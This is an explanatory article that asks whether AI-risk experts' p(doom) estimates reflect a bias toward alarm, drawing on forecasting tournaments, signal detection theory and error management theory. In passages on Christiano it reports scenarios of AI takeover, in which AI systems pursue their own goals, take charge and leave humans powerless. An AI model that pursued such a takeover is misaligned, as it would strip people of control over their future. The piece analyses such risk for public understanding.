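# Asymmetric error costs and possible bias in expert judgments of AI risk

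## The question, the groups and the terms

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could kill most or all of humanity, and some of them estimate the probability that it will, informally called p(doom). Estimates vary widely. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some critics attribute the high estimates to bias. They argue that experts on AI risk lean toward alarm, as people often do when missing a danger would do far more harm than a needless warning. This claim needs to be clearly defined before evidence can test it.

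The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported, and he did not explain how extinction would happen.

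Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that prominent researchers backed the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, had told CNN in an August interview that he put the risk at 10% to 20% and that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

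Critics focused on that weakness. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected to presenting subjective hunches as statistics, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was milder, doubting that exchanging such estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI.

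### Three complaints in one

"The experts are biased toward alarm" can be a complaint about what they believe, what they do, or how they talk. People confuse these complaints, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

As a complaint about belief, the charge of bias means that the experts' probabilities are too high. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, holds a view of this kind. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger's fear really concerns one narrow type of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Such a program would have hacking tools and few safety checks, and would run for days without a human watching. Newport expects these agents to do a great deal of harm, but he does not believe that they can become superintelligent on their own,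 so on his account the extinction figure lacks a mechanism. Whether that objection is right depends on technical evidence about what these systems can do. Another way to show that someone's probabilities are too high is to check whether events they gave a 10% chance in past forecasts happened much less often than one time in ten. Sincerity is irrelevant to both tests, since a researcher can be sincerely afraid and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

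As a complaint about action, it means that the experts want to respond to chances that other people would ignore. A person can do that with a low probability, or with no particular probability in mind. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, yet he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. A critic who wants to call this reasoning biased therefore has to dispute the costs and benefits rather than an inflated probability, for example by doubting that mathematicians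 can achieve the 0.1% or by showing that the same effort would save more lives elsewhere. The relevant quantity is the action threshold, the probability above which acting against a threat has a lower expected cost than not acting.

When the complaint is about speech, it means that the experts sound more frightened than they are. Harford points out that people make forecasts to win attention or build a reputation as well as to guide decisions. Earlier in the year, Newport had accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling" in a newspaper article. Wright reports that other sceptics suspected a marketing stunt while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that he and his colleagues were simply scared. His denial is weak evidence, because someone who was exaggerating would say the same. Better evidence would come from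 comparing what the same people say in public and in private, or from looking at what they give up for their beliefs. Coxon's resignation is a small piece of evidence of the second kind.

The little that is known about private opinion mostly suggests that experts are not exaggerating the risk in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and express fear in private. Axios reporters, after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, described them as increasingly "spooked". Before the present boom, a commenter in a forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that public statements had given the low end of what researchers believed, citing a 2017 summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1% to 10%. All of this deserves only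 modest weight, because it comes from insiders or from reporters who talk to them, and some of them would like the public to worry more. But there is even less evidence for the charge of exaggeration, which so far rests on a motive and a suspicion.

The three complaints can be true or false in any combination. A researcher might overestimate the danger in private, understate it in public, and still be right to act on it. People can also find a warning more alarming than its author intended, even when nobody has exaggerated. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An outsider takes it as a literal probability, like a 10% chance that a plane will crash, which almost no passenger would accept.

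### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

"Doom" has no agreed definition. Some people mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Forecasting studies need outcomes that a judge could in principle check, so they use more precise definitions. The most cited comparison of experts with other forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament, which defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. It defined AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population.

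Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control of their future and cannot get it back, whether or not many of them die. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, described such an outcome in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In the "AI takeover" he fears, AI systems pursue goals of their own and are in charge on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in such a takeover, but he would count it as a disaster even if nobody did.

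Extinction almost always counts as a catastrophe (a very slow decline might take longer than the five-year limit), so a consistent forecaster gives catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction. Disempowerment overlaps with both but doesn't include every case of either. People can survive it, and a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill billions without any AI taking over.

One person can therefore hold several different estimates. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how the ones Christiano published in 2023 fit together. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave a further 9% to most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15% to humanity ruining its prospects in some other way, such as by creating a permanent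 dystopia. These add up to a 20% chance that most humans die (11 + 9) and a 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future (22 + 9 + 15). A journalist could fairly have reported his p(doom) that year as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

Dates and assumptions also complicate Christiano's warnings of 2026. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees safety, according to the foundation's announcement. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) contains two probabilities, which he offered to communicate his subjective beliefs and not as the output of a model. Two months later he spoke in Toronto alongside Hinton, who said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The week after, Christiano gave an interview that Patel published on 16 November (2026, *Paul Christiano*).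 He spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

| Christiano's statement | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September, same statement | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November, lecture (Wells) | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
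| November, interview (Patel) | AI takeover | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| November, interview, same answer | AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

The table's figures of 15% and 50%, given two months apart, can't be compared directly, because the 50% assumes that nobody slows down and the 15% allows for the chance that somebody does. The one-year figures are also hard to compare. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the November answer, but that answer was "more like 10% than 1%", which is a remark about orders of magnitude. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so September's 4% would also have been more like 10% than 1%. Christiano probably did grow more worried over the autumn, since he told the Toronto audience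 that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, but we can't tell by how much from the published numbers.

Wright notes that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure had no ten-year limit, and existential risk usually covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. It therefore doesn't contradict his later "more than 10%" for the death of all humans within a decade, and the lower number doesn't show that he has become less worried. Such details are easily lost in retelling. Shendruk, for example, gave the deadline as 2030 instead of a decade away when criticising Hubinger's number.

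The deadline alone can change an estimate tenfold. Harford describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Their estimated probability that AI will kill around a billion people is below 0.5% for a 2030 deadline and below 5% for 2050.

### Errors and groups

A false positive, or false alarm, means treating a threat as real when it is not, as when a city evacuates for a hurricane that turns out to sea. A false negative, or miss, means treating a real threat as absent. Both terms apply to yes-or-no responses, not to probabilities. If Hubinger says "more than 10%" and humanity is alive in 2036, that alone will not show he was wrong, because his estimate allowed for a nearly 90% chance of survival.

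Probabilities have a different standard, calibration, which is how closely they match actual frequencies. Events given a 10% probability, for example, should happen about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, each precise enough to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed the usual method, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

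Systematic bias is error in the same direction across many judgments, while scatter is variation among them. The figures people quoted in September range from just above zero to 99.99%, so many of these people must be badly wrong, but their average could still be too high, too low or about right. To detect bias, an investigator has to compare the figures with outcomes or with the estimates of a group that has less reason to be biased.

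Studies therefore compare two kinds of forecaster. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a subject, here usually AI or existential risk, and superforecasters for their unusually accurate records on short-run questions, typically in politics and economics. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public treats an alignment researcher's figure as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. He is right that knowing how AI systems work and knowing how to forecast are separate skills. Superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they too have no record of predicting extinction.

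In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median domain expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap alone is equally consistent with the experts' figure being about eight times too high, as the charge of bias implies, and with the superforecasters' figure being about eight times too low.

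### Judging an estimate, in order

Someone with a figure like that 3% in hand can take the problem in this order:

1. Work out what a false positive and a false negative would each cost, and from those costs the probability at which action begins to pay.
2. Keep that threshold apart from the estimate. A forecaster who raises the probability because the stakes are high, and then weighs the stakes again when deciding, has counted them twice.
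3. Pin down what the figure measures: the outcome, the deadline, the assumptions, the wording of the question and the people who answered it.
4. Set the experts' figure beside that of a group chosen for forecasting skill, and find out what the two groups actually disagree about.
5. Look up how each group's earlier forecasts turned out, wherever the dates have passed.
6. Ask how people came to count as experts on AI risk, and what they stand to gain or lose if others believe them.
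7. Check how often comparable warnings in other fields proved right.
8. Decide whether erring toward alarm is worth its price for the particular measure under consideration. A probability that justifies a cheap precaution may not justify an expensive one.

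## How error costs set the point at which to act

Whether 3% is a lot or a little depends on what it would cost to be wrong. Suppose that a person has to choose whether to act against a threat that may not be real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right response would have cost in the same situation, and let p be the probability that the threat is real. Acting is a mistake only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

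p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It equals 50% if the two errors cost the same, and it falls as the cost of a miss rises. It does not depend on p, so someone can work it out before forming any view about how likely the threat is.

If a household smoke alarm has error costs of F = 1 for a needless alarm and M = 1,000 for an undetected fire, the threshold for sounding is a fire probability of 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. At that probability, 1,001 occasions would include on average one fire and 1,000 cases of burnt toast, so sounding every time and staying silent would each cost 1,000 units. At a probability of 0.5%, 200 occasions would include on average one fire. Sounding every time would then cost 199 units and staying silent 1,000, so sounding is better by a factor of about five even though 199 of every 200 alarms are false. Frequent false alarms therefore don't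 show that the device is badly set, because counting errors ignores how much each one costs.

M is easy to get wrong because it measures the harm that acting would prevent, not the size of the disaster. If leaving the house at the first beep saved only a tenth of what a fire would destroy, the threshold would be about 1%, ten times higher than if leaving saved everything. When a disaster would be very large, people may be tempted to enter the whole loss as M, even if the proposed measure would hardly change the odds.

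The same algebra also gives the cost ratio above which a given probability justifies acting. At the 3% that domain experts gave for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament, acting is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 32 times as much as a false alarm. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the ratio must exceed about 262. The disagreement between the groups changes the decision only for measures whose cost ratio lies between those two numbers.

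### From evidence to a decision

The threshold applies to the probability after all the evidence is in. A detector starts from something rawer, such as a density of smoke particles, and needs a rule for how strong the reading has to be. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, supplies one. Its central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the threat is real than if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the threat is real after the reading are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Acting pays when those odds exceed F/M, so the detector should respond when

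likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the base rate, the probability of the threat before the reading. The threshold rises when threats are rarer and falls when misses do more harm. If one puff of kitchen smoke in 10,000 comes from a dangerous fire, the costs used above give a threshold of about 10. Even with such high stakes, acting requires a reading about ten times as probable in a dangerous fire as over a toaster.

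When the threat is more common, much weaker evidence can justify acting. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, imagine an animal that meets nine sticks for every snake. If a bite were no worse than a needless jump, the animal should jump only at a shape at least nine times as typical of snakes as of sticks. If a bite is fifty times as bad as a needless jump, the required ratio drops from 9 to 0.18, so the animal should jump even at a shape five times as typical of sticks as of snakes.

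Two properties determine how often a detector errs. Sensitivity is how well its readings separate real threats from harmless causes, and the criterion is the reading at which it responds. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the difference with two people who try to recognise 25 faces they have seen before among 25 new ones. One calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old". The other calls 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones "old". Their memories are equally good, since for both people the average memory signals from old and new faces are two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2). The second person gets fewer answers right overall, 74% against 84%, because they say "old" on weaker evidence.

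Anyone can choose to move the point at which they act, but doing so reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better detector. Smoke alarm engineers have tried to build one using a statistical method. According to *Home Smoke Alarms*, a report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the method uses data from fire studies to distinguish conditions that warrant an alarm from those that don't. The prototypes in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Smart Smoke Alarm* did well in fire tests, and in a limited set of nuisance tests they sounded only as conditions approached real danger.

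A researcher who warns about AI more often than colleagues do could likewise have better information or a lower criterion, and we can't tell which from the number of warnings. Wixted describes a faulty memory test that contains only old faces, so a person with no memory can score 100% by saying "old" every time. Praising experts for the dangers they foresaw has the same flaw unless we also count their false alarms.

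### The smoke detector principle

Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, used this mathematics to explain why the body's defences often seem excessive. People vomit food that would not have harmed them and panic when there is no danger, and doctors can usually suppress these responses with drugs without causing harm. Nesse's smoke detector principle is that a well-designed defence gives many false alarms when a false alarm does little harm and a miss does a lot. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, so an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (Nesse, 2005) has an earlier version of the example, with 300 kilocalories for fleeing and 300,000 for an attack. The threshold is then 0.1%,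 and 999 of every 1,000 flights at that threshold are false alarms.

Nesse's formula, the cost of the response divided by the cost of the danger, is equivalent to F/(F + M). An animal that flees from a real lion still uses energy on the flight, so the cost of a miss, M, is the cost of the danger minus the cost of the flight. In the first example, M is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 calories, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1%.

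These shares of false alarms hold only at the threshold. Most real dangers give stronger evidence than the threshold requires, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all responses. Nesse calculated this smaller share for several cases in the 2005 paper, assuming bell-shaped distributions of evidence.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cues that come from real danger | Sensitivity (d′) | Real dangers missed | Harmless cues that trigger a response | Responses that are false alarms |
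|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.4% | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.0004% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% |

The last row corrects an error by Nesse, who wrote that doubling the sensitivity leaves the response to harmless cues unchanged and improves things "only a little". The 65% in that row follows only if the response rate to harmless cues falls from 91% to about 21%. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss 1,000, the average cost per cue then drops from 0.86 to 0.26. Always responding would cost 0.90, so choosing the best criterion saves the less sensitive animal almost nothing and the more sensitive one about 70%. When error costs are this unequal, better information is worth much more than a finer adjustment of the criterion. Misses rise slightly in the last row because the best criterion uses the whole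 improvement to avoid false alarms. A somewhat lower criterion would have reduced both errors, to about 0.02% of dangers missed and 31% of harmless cues answered.

### Error management theory

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended the argument from bodily defences to judgment. They proposed that if one kind of error was consistently more expensive over evolutionary history, natural selection biased the human mind toward the cheaper one. The biased mind makes more mistakes than an unbiased one would, but they cost less in total. (Cautious behaviour does not strictly require a distorted belief, a distinction that McKay and Efferson stress in *The subtleties of error management*.)

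Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. They argued that an ancestral man lost more by missing a willing partner than by being rebuffed, and that an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a suitor and being left with a child than by making him wait. Men should therefore overestimate women's sexual interest, which psychologists had already observed, and women should underestimate men's commitment, which was a new prediction. Haselton and Buss found that women did underestimate commitment in a study of 217 people and again in one of 289. Women thought signs such as spending money on a partner indicated less commitment than men said they meant by them. The gap remained when both sexes judged a third man, so men's wish to present themselves well probably does not explain it. *Error Management Theory and the Evolution of Cognitive Bias* (Seixas and Al-Shawaf, 2023) adds that, as the theory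 predicts, men did not overestimate their own sisters' sexual interest.

The observations have held up better than the explanation. *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception* (2014) reports similar misjudgments among 308 Norwegian students, and in *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, a speed-meeting study of 199 people, women again underestimated men's interest. But *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest*, a study of 1,226 speed-daters, attributes the difference between the sexes to attitudes toward casual sex and to men projecting their own interest onto women. The difference became negligible when those factors were controlled. More fundamentally, *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* points out that nobody can measure a woman's true intentions directly, so the same data would appear if women understated their interest and men judged it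 accurately. The same problem applies to calling the experts' 3% biased, since there is no true value to compare it with.

Other experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the correct answer. The psychologist John Neuhoff and colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables and asked listeners to judge the sounds. Listeners thought that sounds of rising loudness, which usually signal an approaching object, were closer and moving faster than matched sounds of falling loudness. Seixas and Al-Shawaf report that this bias is larger in people in poor physical condition, who would need more time to get out of the way. In other experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, participants saw pictures and received electric shocks, then estimated how often the two had gone together. They overestimated the link between shocks and snakes or spiders, but not the link between shocks and flowers,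 mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets, which are a real source of shocks. If the evolutionary explanation is right, this bias applies to dangers our ancestors faced but not to modern dangers that are worse.

Fear can make people see threats that are not there. In one experiment in Haselton and Nettle's review, mostly white participants who had watched frightening film clips saw more anger in neutral male faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. But fear does not always lower the criterion. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people under threat of an electric shock became better at telling targets from lures but no readier to report a target. Their criterion did shift with the base rate, as the formula recommends, and they demanded more evidence after a run of trials with few targets. So if a researcher is frightened, as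 several at Anthropic say they are, that alone does not show that the researcher's estimate is inflated.

### Optimism about oneself, fear of the surroundings

Error management theory predicts optimism rather than alarm when trying takes little effort and success is valuable, because giving up too soon is then the worse error. Haselton and Nettle cite the illusion of control, in which people who press a key believe they influence events that are in fact random. Pressing a useless key wastes very little effort, but failing to press a useful one could mean a large loss.

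Haselton and Nettle combine the two predictions in the "paranoid optimist", a person who fears their surroundings but overrates what they can achieve in them. Two findings fit this description. In a meta-analysis of more than 70 life-satisfaction studies in nine countries, people tended to believe that their own lives were improving while life in their country was getting worse. In a study of road accidents, people thought they were less likely than average to be in a crash when they were driving, but not when they were passengers.

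People underestimate their own chances of illness, and Haselton and Nettle concede that this looks at first like the opposite of what their theory predicts for a danger. They answer that people are being optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy. That may be true, but it also shows how easily the theory can fit either overestimation or underestimation when a danger is partly under someone's control.

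AI is a danger of that kind for the people who build it. The theory predicts that they will underestimate the risk if they think of themselves as drivers, and overestimate it if they feel like passengers in a race that no single company can stop. The theory therefore does not generally support the claim that AI experts lean toward alarm, and it predicts the opposite for the most confident developers.

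### A threat without precedent

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues make the broadest claims for the theory in *The evolution of error* (2013). They point out that the two possible errors in any kind of decision have almost certainly never been equally harmful, and conclude that biases toward the less harmful error should be the norm among animals. They found the same logic in studies of animal foraging, medicine, international relations and environmental policy, few of which cited each other. But they distinguish an engineering principle, which anyone can apply deliberately, from an evolved bias, which natural selection tuned to past environments and which may do harm now.

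According to Seixas and Al-Shawaf, a bias can evolve only if uncertainty and unequal error costs both recur over evolutionary time. For the bias to fit its task, the ratio of the costs also has to stay fairly stable, and people's errors have to affect how many descendants they leave. Snakes meet these conditions because our ancestors encountered them repeatedly, a bite was always much worse than a needless jump, and people who jumped more readily survived more often.

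Natural selection can't have given people a bias tuned to extinction by a new technology, because that threat meets only some of the conditions for such a bias to evolve. The risk is uncertain and the costs of the two errors are unequal, but no human has ever faced an AI system more capable than humanity, so selection has had no occasions to work on. The cost ratio isn't stable either, because the cost of a false alarm depends on whether the response is a safety test or a halt to an entire industry. The condition that fails most completely is feedback through survival. Snakes kill careless people more often than careful ones, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill the worried and the unworried together, leaving selection no difference to act on.

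A bias that evolved for something else could still affect how people judge AI, and Johnson and colleagues warn of such spillover between domains. One such bias may be the tendency to see minds behind events. In a classic experiment that Haselton and Nettle cite, people who watched moving circles and squares found it hard not to see them as chasing, wanting and escaping. People could easily react the same way to a system that converses fluently and mistake it for a hostile agent, which would raise their estimates of danger. But people acquire fears of guns, cars and electrical outlets less readily than fears of snakes, so they might not fear a machine enough if it resembles no ancient predator. We cannot tell from the theory which influence is stronger. The gap in the 2022 tournament is even harder to explain this way, because the superforecasters who gave 0.38% inherited the same biases as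 the experts who gave 3%. An evolutionary explanation of the experts' figure would have to include something that affected only one of the groups.

The threshold formula does not depend on this history. It compares expected costs, which is as valid for a single decision as for a thousand. But a single decision gives people no chance to learn from repetition. A homeowner finds out over the years how often toast sets off the alarm, and Nesse notes that animals raise their thresholds when repeated cues bring no harm. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, people have to estimate F, M and p in advance, and any of these estimates can be badly wrong.

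### When alarms are not cheap

The most common way to misuse the smoke detector argument is to describe the stakes and leave out the cost of a false alarm, F. If F is zero, the threshold for acting is zero and every conceivable threat justifies action. Treating M, the cost of a missed threat, as infinite has the same effect. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, calls the smoke detector principle "really just a restatement of Pascal's Wager", Blaise Pascal's argument that the smallest chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. The comparison exposes a weakness, because an infinite stake justifies any precaution with some chance of helping, even two that contradict each other. For example, it would justify stopping AI research because AI might kill everyone, and also speeding it up because AI might prevent some other extinction.

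Small costs also add up. Nesse's 2005 paper gives the example of towns that forbid parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If a parking space is worth $10 a day, the ban costs at least a million dollars for each day that firefighters use the hydrant, and the only benefit is slightly quicker access. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

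The costs can also fall on someone other than the person who decides. Nesse mentions doctors who order more tests than are good for the patient because they fear a lawsuit. A threshold that protects the doctor may be too low for the patient, who bears the discomfort and risk of the tests. An adviser is in the same position if people would blame them for a missed disaster but not for a wasteful precaution. Other costs appear only later, such as the loss of trust after repeated false alarms.

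When decisions repeat, the best response to danger can be the opposite of what the standard formula recommends, because the formula treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show this in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* with a model of an animal that uses one unit of energy in each period, finds two if it forages, and reproduces once it has stored ten. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages while a predator is near. According to the standard formula, the animal should flee more readily when predators are more common. In the model it fled less readily, because an animal that fled from every rustle would use up its reserves and then have to forage in the same danger later. The reversal depends on the danger persisting and on each flight leaving the animal weaker. When the danger is likely to pass soon, it makes sense for the animal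 to wait.

A temporary precaution against AI can resemble either case. A short delay that developers use to fix a known fault resembles waiting for a predator to leave. A delay that uses up money or political support while the danger stays the same only postpones the risky decision to a time when fewer resources remain. This second kind of delay also prevents later precautions that would have needed those resources, and a calculation that counts only the immediate losses will set the threshold for acting too low.

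Most defences come in degrees, although fleeing is close to all-or-nothing. Nesse models a graded defence such as coughing, where the cost rises steadily with the level of defence and the remaining harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The best level minimises the sum of the two. With Nesse's illustrative curves, that level is about 4.4 units. Three units too few adds about 0.31 to the total cost, while three too many adds only 0.06, so someone unsure of the exact level should err on the high side. The asymmetry can also be reversed. A fever helps the body fight infection, but above a certain temperature it risks causing seizures, so someone unsure how much fever is best should err on the low side.

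If the only choice were whether to adopt a single measure with a threshold of 1%, the experts, at 3%, would adopt it and the superforecasters, at 0.38%, would reject it. If the level of defence can vary, and the harm in Nesse's curves is weighted only by its probability, the best level is about 0.67 units for the experts and 0.18 for the superforecasters. Both groups should then act, but the experts should do nearly four times as much. The curves are invented, so the exact ratio means little, but the pattern will hold wherever the first steps of a defence are the most effective. The exception is a measure that achieves nothing until it is nearly complete, such as a ban that fails if one large country stays out.

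## Keeping the probability separate from the decision

The action threshold can be as low as 1% or 0.1% because it already accounts for the harm that a missed catastrophe would do. Someone who also raises their probability estimate to be on the safe side counts that harm twice and will take some precautions that do more harm than good.

### Counting the stakes twice

Suppose a threat has a true probability of 1% and a precaution is worth taking only above 5%. A 5% threshold means that a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, so let the costs be 19 and 1. The expected cost is 0.99 with the precaution and 0.19 without it, so doing nothing is better. Now suppose an adviser, thinking of how bad a miss would be, reports the probability as 10%. At 10%, the precaution seems to cost 0.90 and doing nothing 1.90. The decision-maker takes the precaution, expecting to save 1 unit, but on average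 loses 0.80 more than doing nothing would. Across a hundred separate threats like this one, taking every precaution would on average cost 99 units and prevent one loss of 19.

The opposite error is to treat a small probability as zero. If the threshold for acting is 0.1%, a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1 unit, a true probability of 1% gives an expected loss of 0.99 units with the precaution and 9.99 without it. A person who calls 1% "not a real risk" and does nothing therefore loses 9 more units on average than one who takes the precaution. The phrase expresses a decision that the risk is too small to act on, even though it sounds like a factual description, and nobody can make that decision well without knowing the loss from acting.

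A wrong probability estimate changes the decision about a precaution only if the threshold for taking it lies between the estimate and the true probability. Padding an estimate can therefore seem harmless for a long time, until somebody uses the padded figure to decide on a precaution whose threshold, say 5%, lies between the two.

The psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates the argument with a thermometer in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011). Someone who keeps dressing too warmly could reset the thermometer to show 70°F when it is really 65°F, or could leave the thermometer alone and put on a sweater at 60°F instead of 65°F. Either change would fix the overdressing. But the reset thermometer will also show 35°F when it is really 30°F, and the owner will leave the potted plants outside to freeze. Pinker concludes that if more than one decision depends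 on a piece of information, the decision rule is the right thing to adjust.

In Kurzban's *Mice Managing Mistakes* (2012), a mouse sees cheese on the far side of a trench. She estimates the value of the cheese, the harm a fall would do and her chance of clearing the gap, and jumps if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. If she also raises her estimate of the chance because the cheese is large, she counts its size twice and will make some jumps that aren't worth the risk. Kurzban also considers a mouse who manages her errors entirely by distorting her estimate of the chance. When she sees a small piece of cheese, she underestimates her chance of clearing the gap and rightly stays where she is. If a cat then arrives, jumping becomes one of her escape routes, and she underestimates how likely it is to work.

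An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI has many uses. A government might use it to divide money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and if advisers have inflated only the AI figure, too much will go to AI safety. A company might cite the same figure as a reason to build powerful AI before a less careful rival does, so a high estimate doesn't reliably produce caution. Listeners can also start to discount estimates they expect to be inflated. Johnson and colleagues describe a possible arms race in courtship, in which men exaggerate women's interest, women become more guarded to compensate, and men exaggerate further. If the public came to assume that experts multiply their estimates by ten, an expert who meant 3% would have to say 30% to be understood.

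Experts are most tempted to inflate a probability when they think decision-makers have set their threshold for acting too high. Pinker compares two minds facing a venture that has a 35% chance of success and is worth the risk. One acts only above 50%, so it has to believe that the chance is 70%. The other acts above 30% and believes the truth. Both take the venture. An expert advising officials who act only when a disaster is probable might likewise exaggerate the probability, and for that one decision it could work. But the officials would then have a wrong probability as well as a bad threshold. Arguing openly for a lower threshold corrects the threshold itself.

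### Whether caution requires a false belief

If an accurate belief and a cautious decision rule are enough to guard against the worse error, it is odd that natural selection would produce a false belief instead. Researchers in error management theory have argued about this for years, because the theory's proponents often switched between cautious rules and false beliefs without saying so. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) distinguish a behavioural bias, in which a person makes one kind of error more often than the other, from a cognitive bias, in which a person's beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. They use Bayes' theorem to define what the evidence supports.

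McKay and Efferson give the example of a man for whom a missed opportunity is so much worse than a rebuff that he should approach any woman with more than a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows it, he'll approach every woman he meets and fail 98% of the time. His beliefs are accurate, though he seems deluded to an onlooker. They point out that ordinary decision theory also recommends this behaviour. Error management theory adds something new only if it includes the claim that natural selection also distorted the beliefs, which requires assuming that something prevented our ancestors from having accurate ones. Without such an obstacle, even the listeners who hear an approaching sound as closer than it is would do better to judge its arrival correctly and get ready early.

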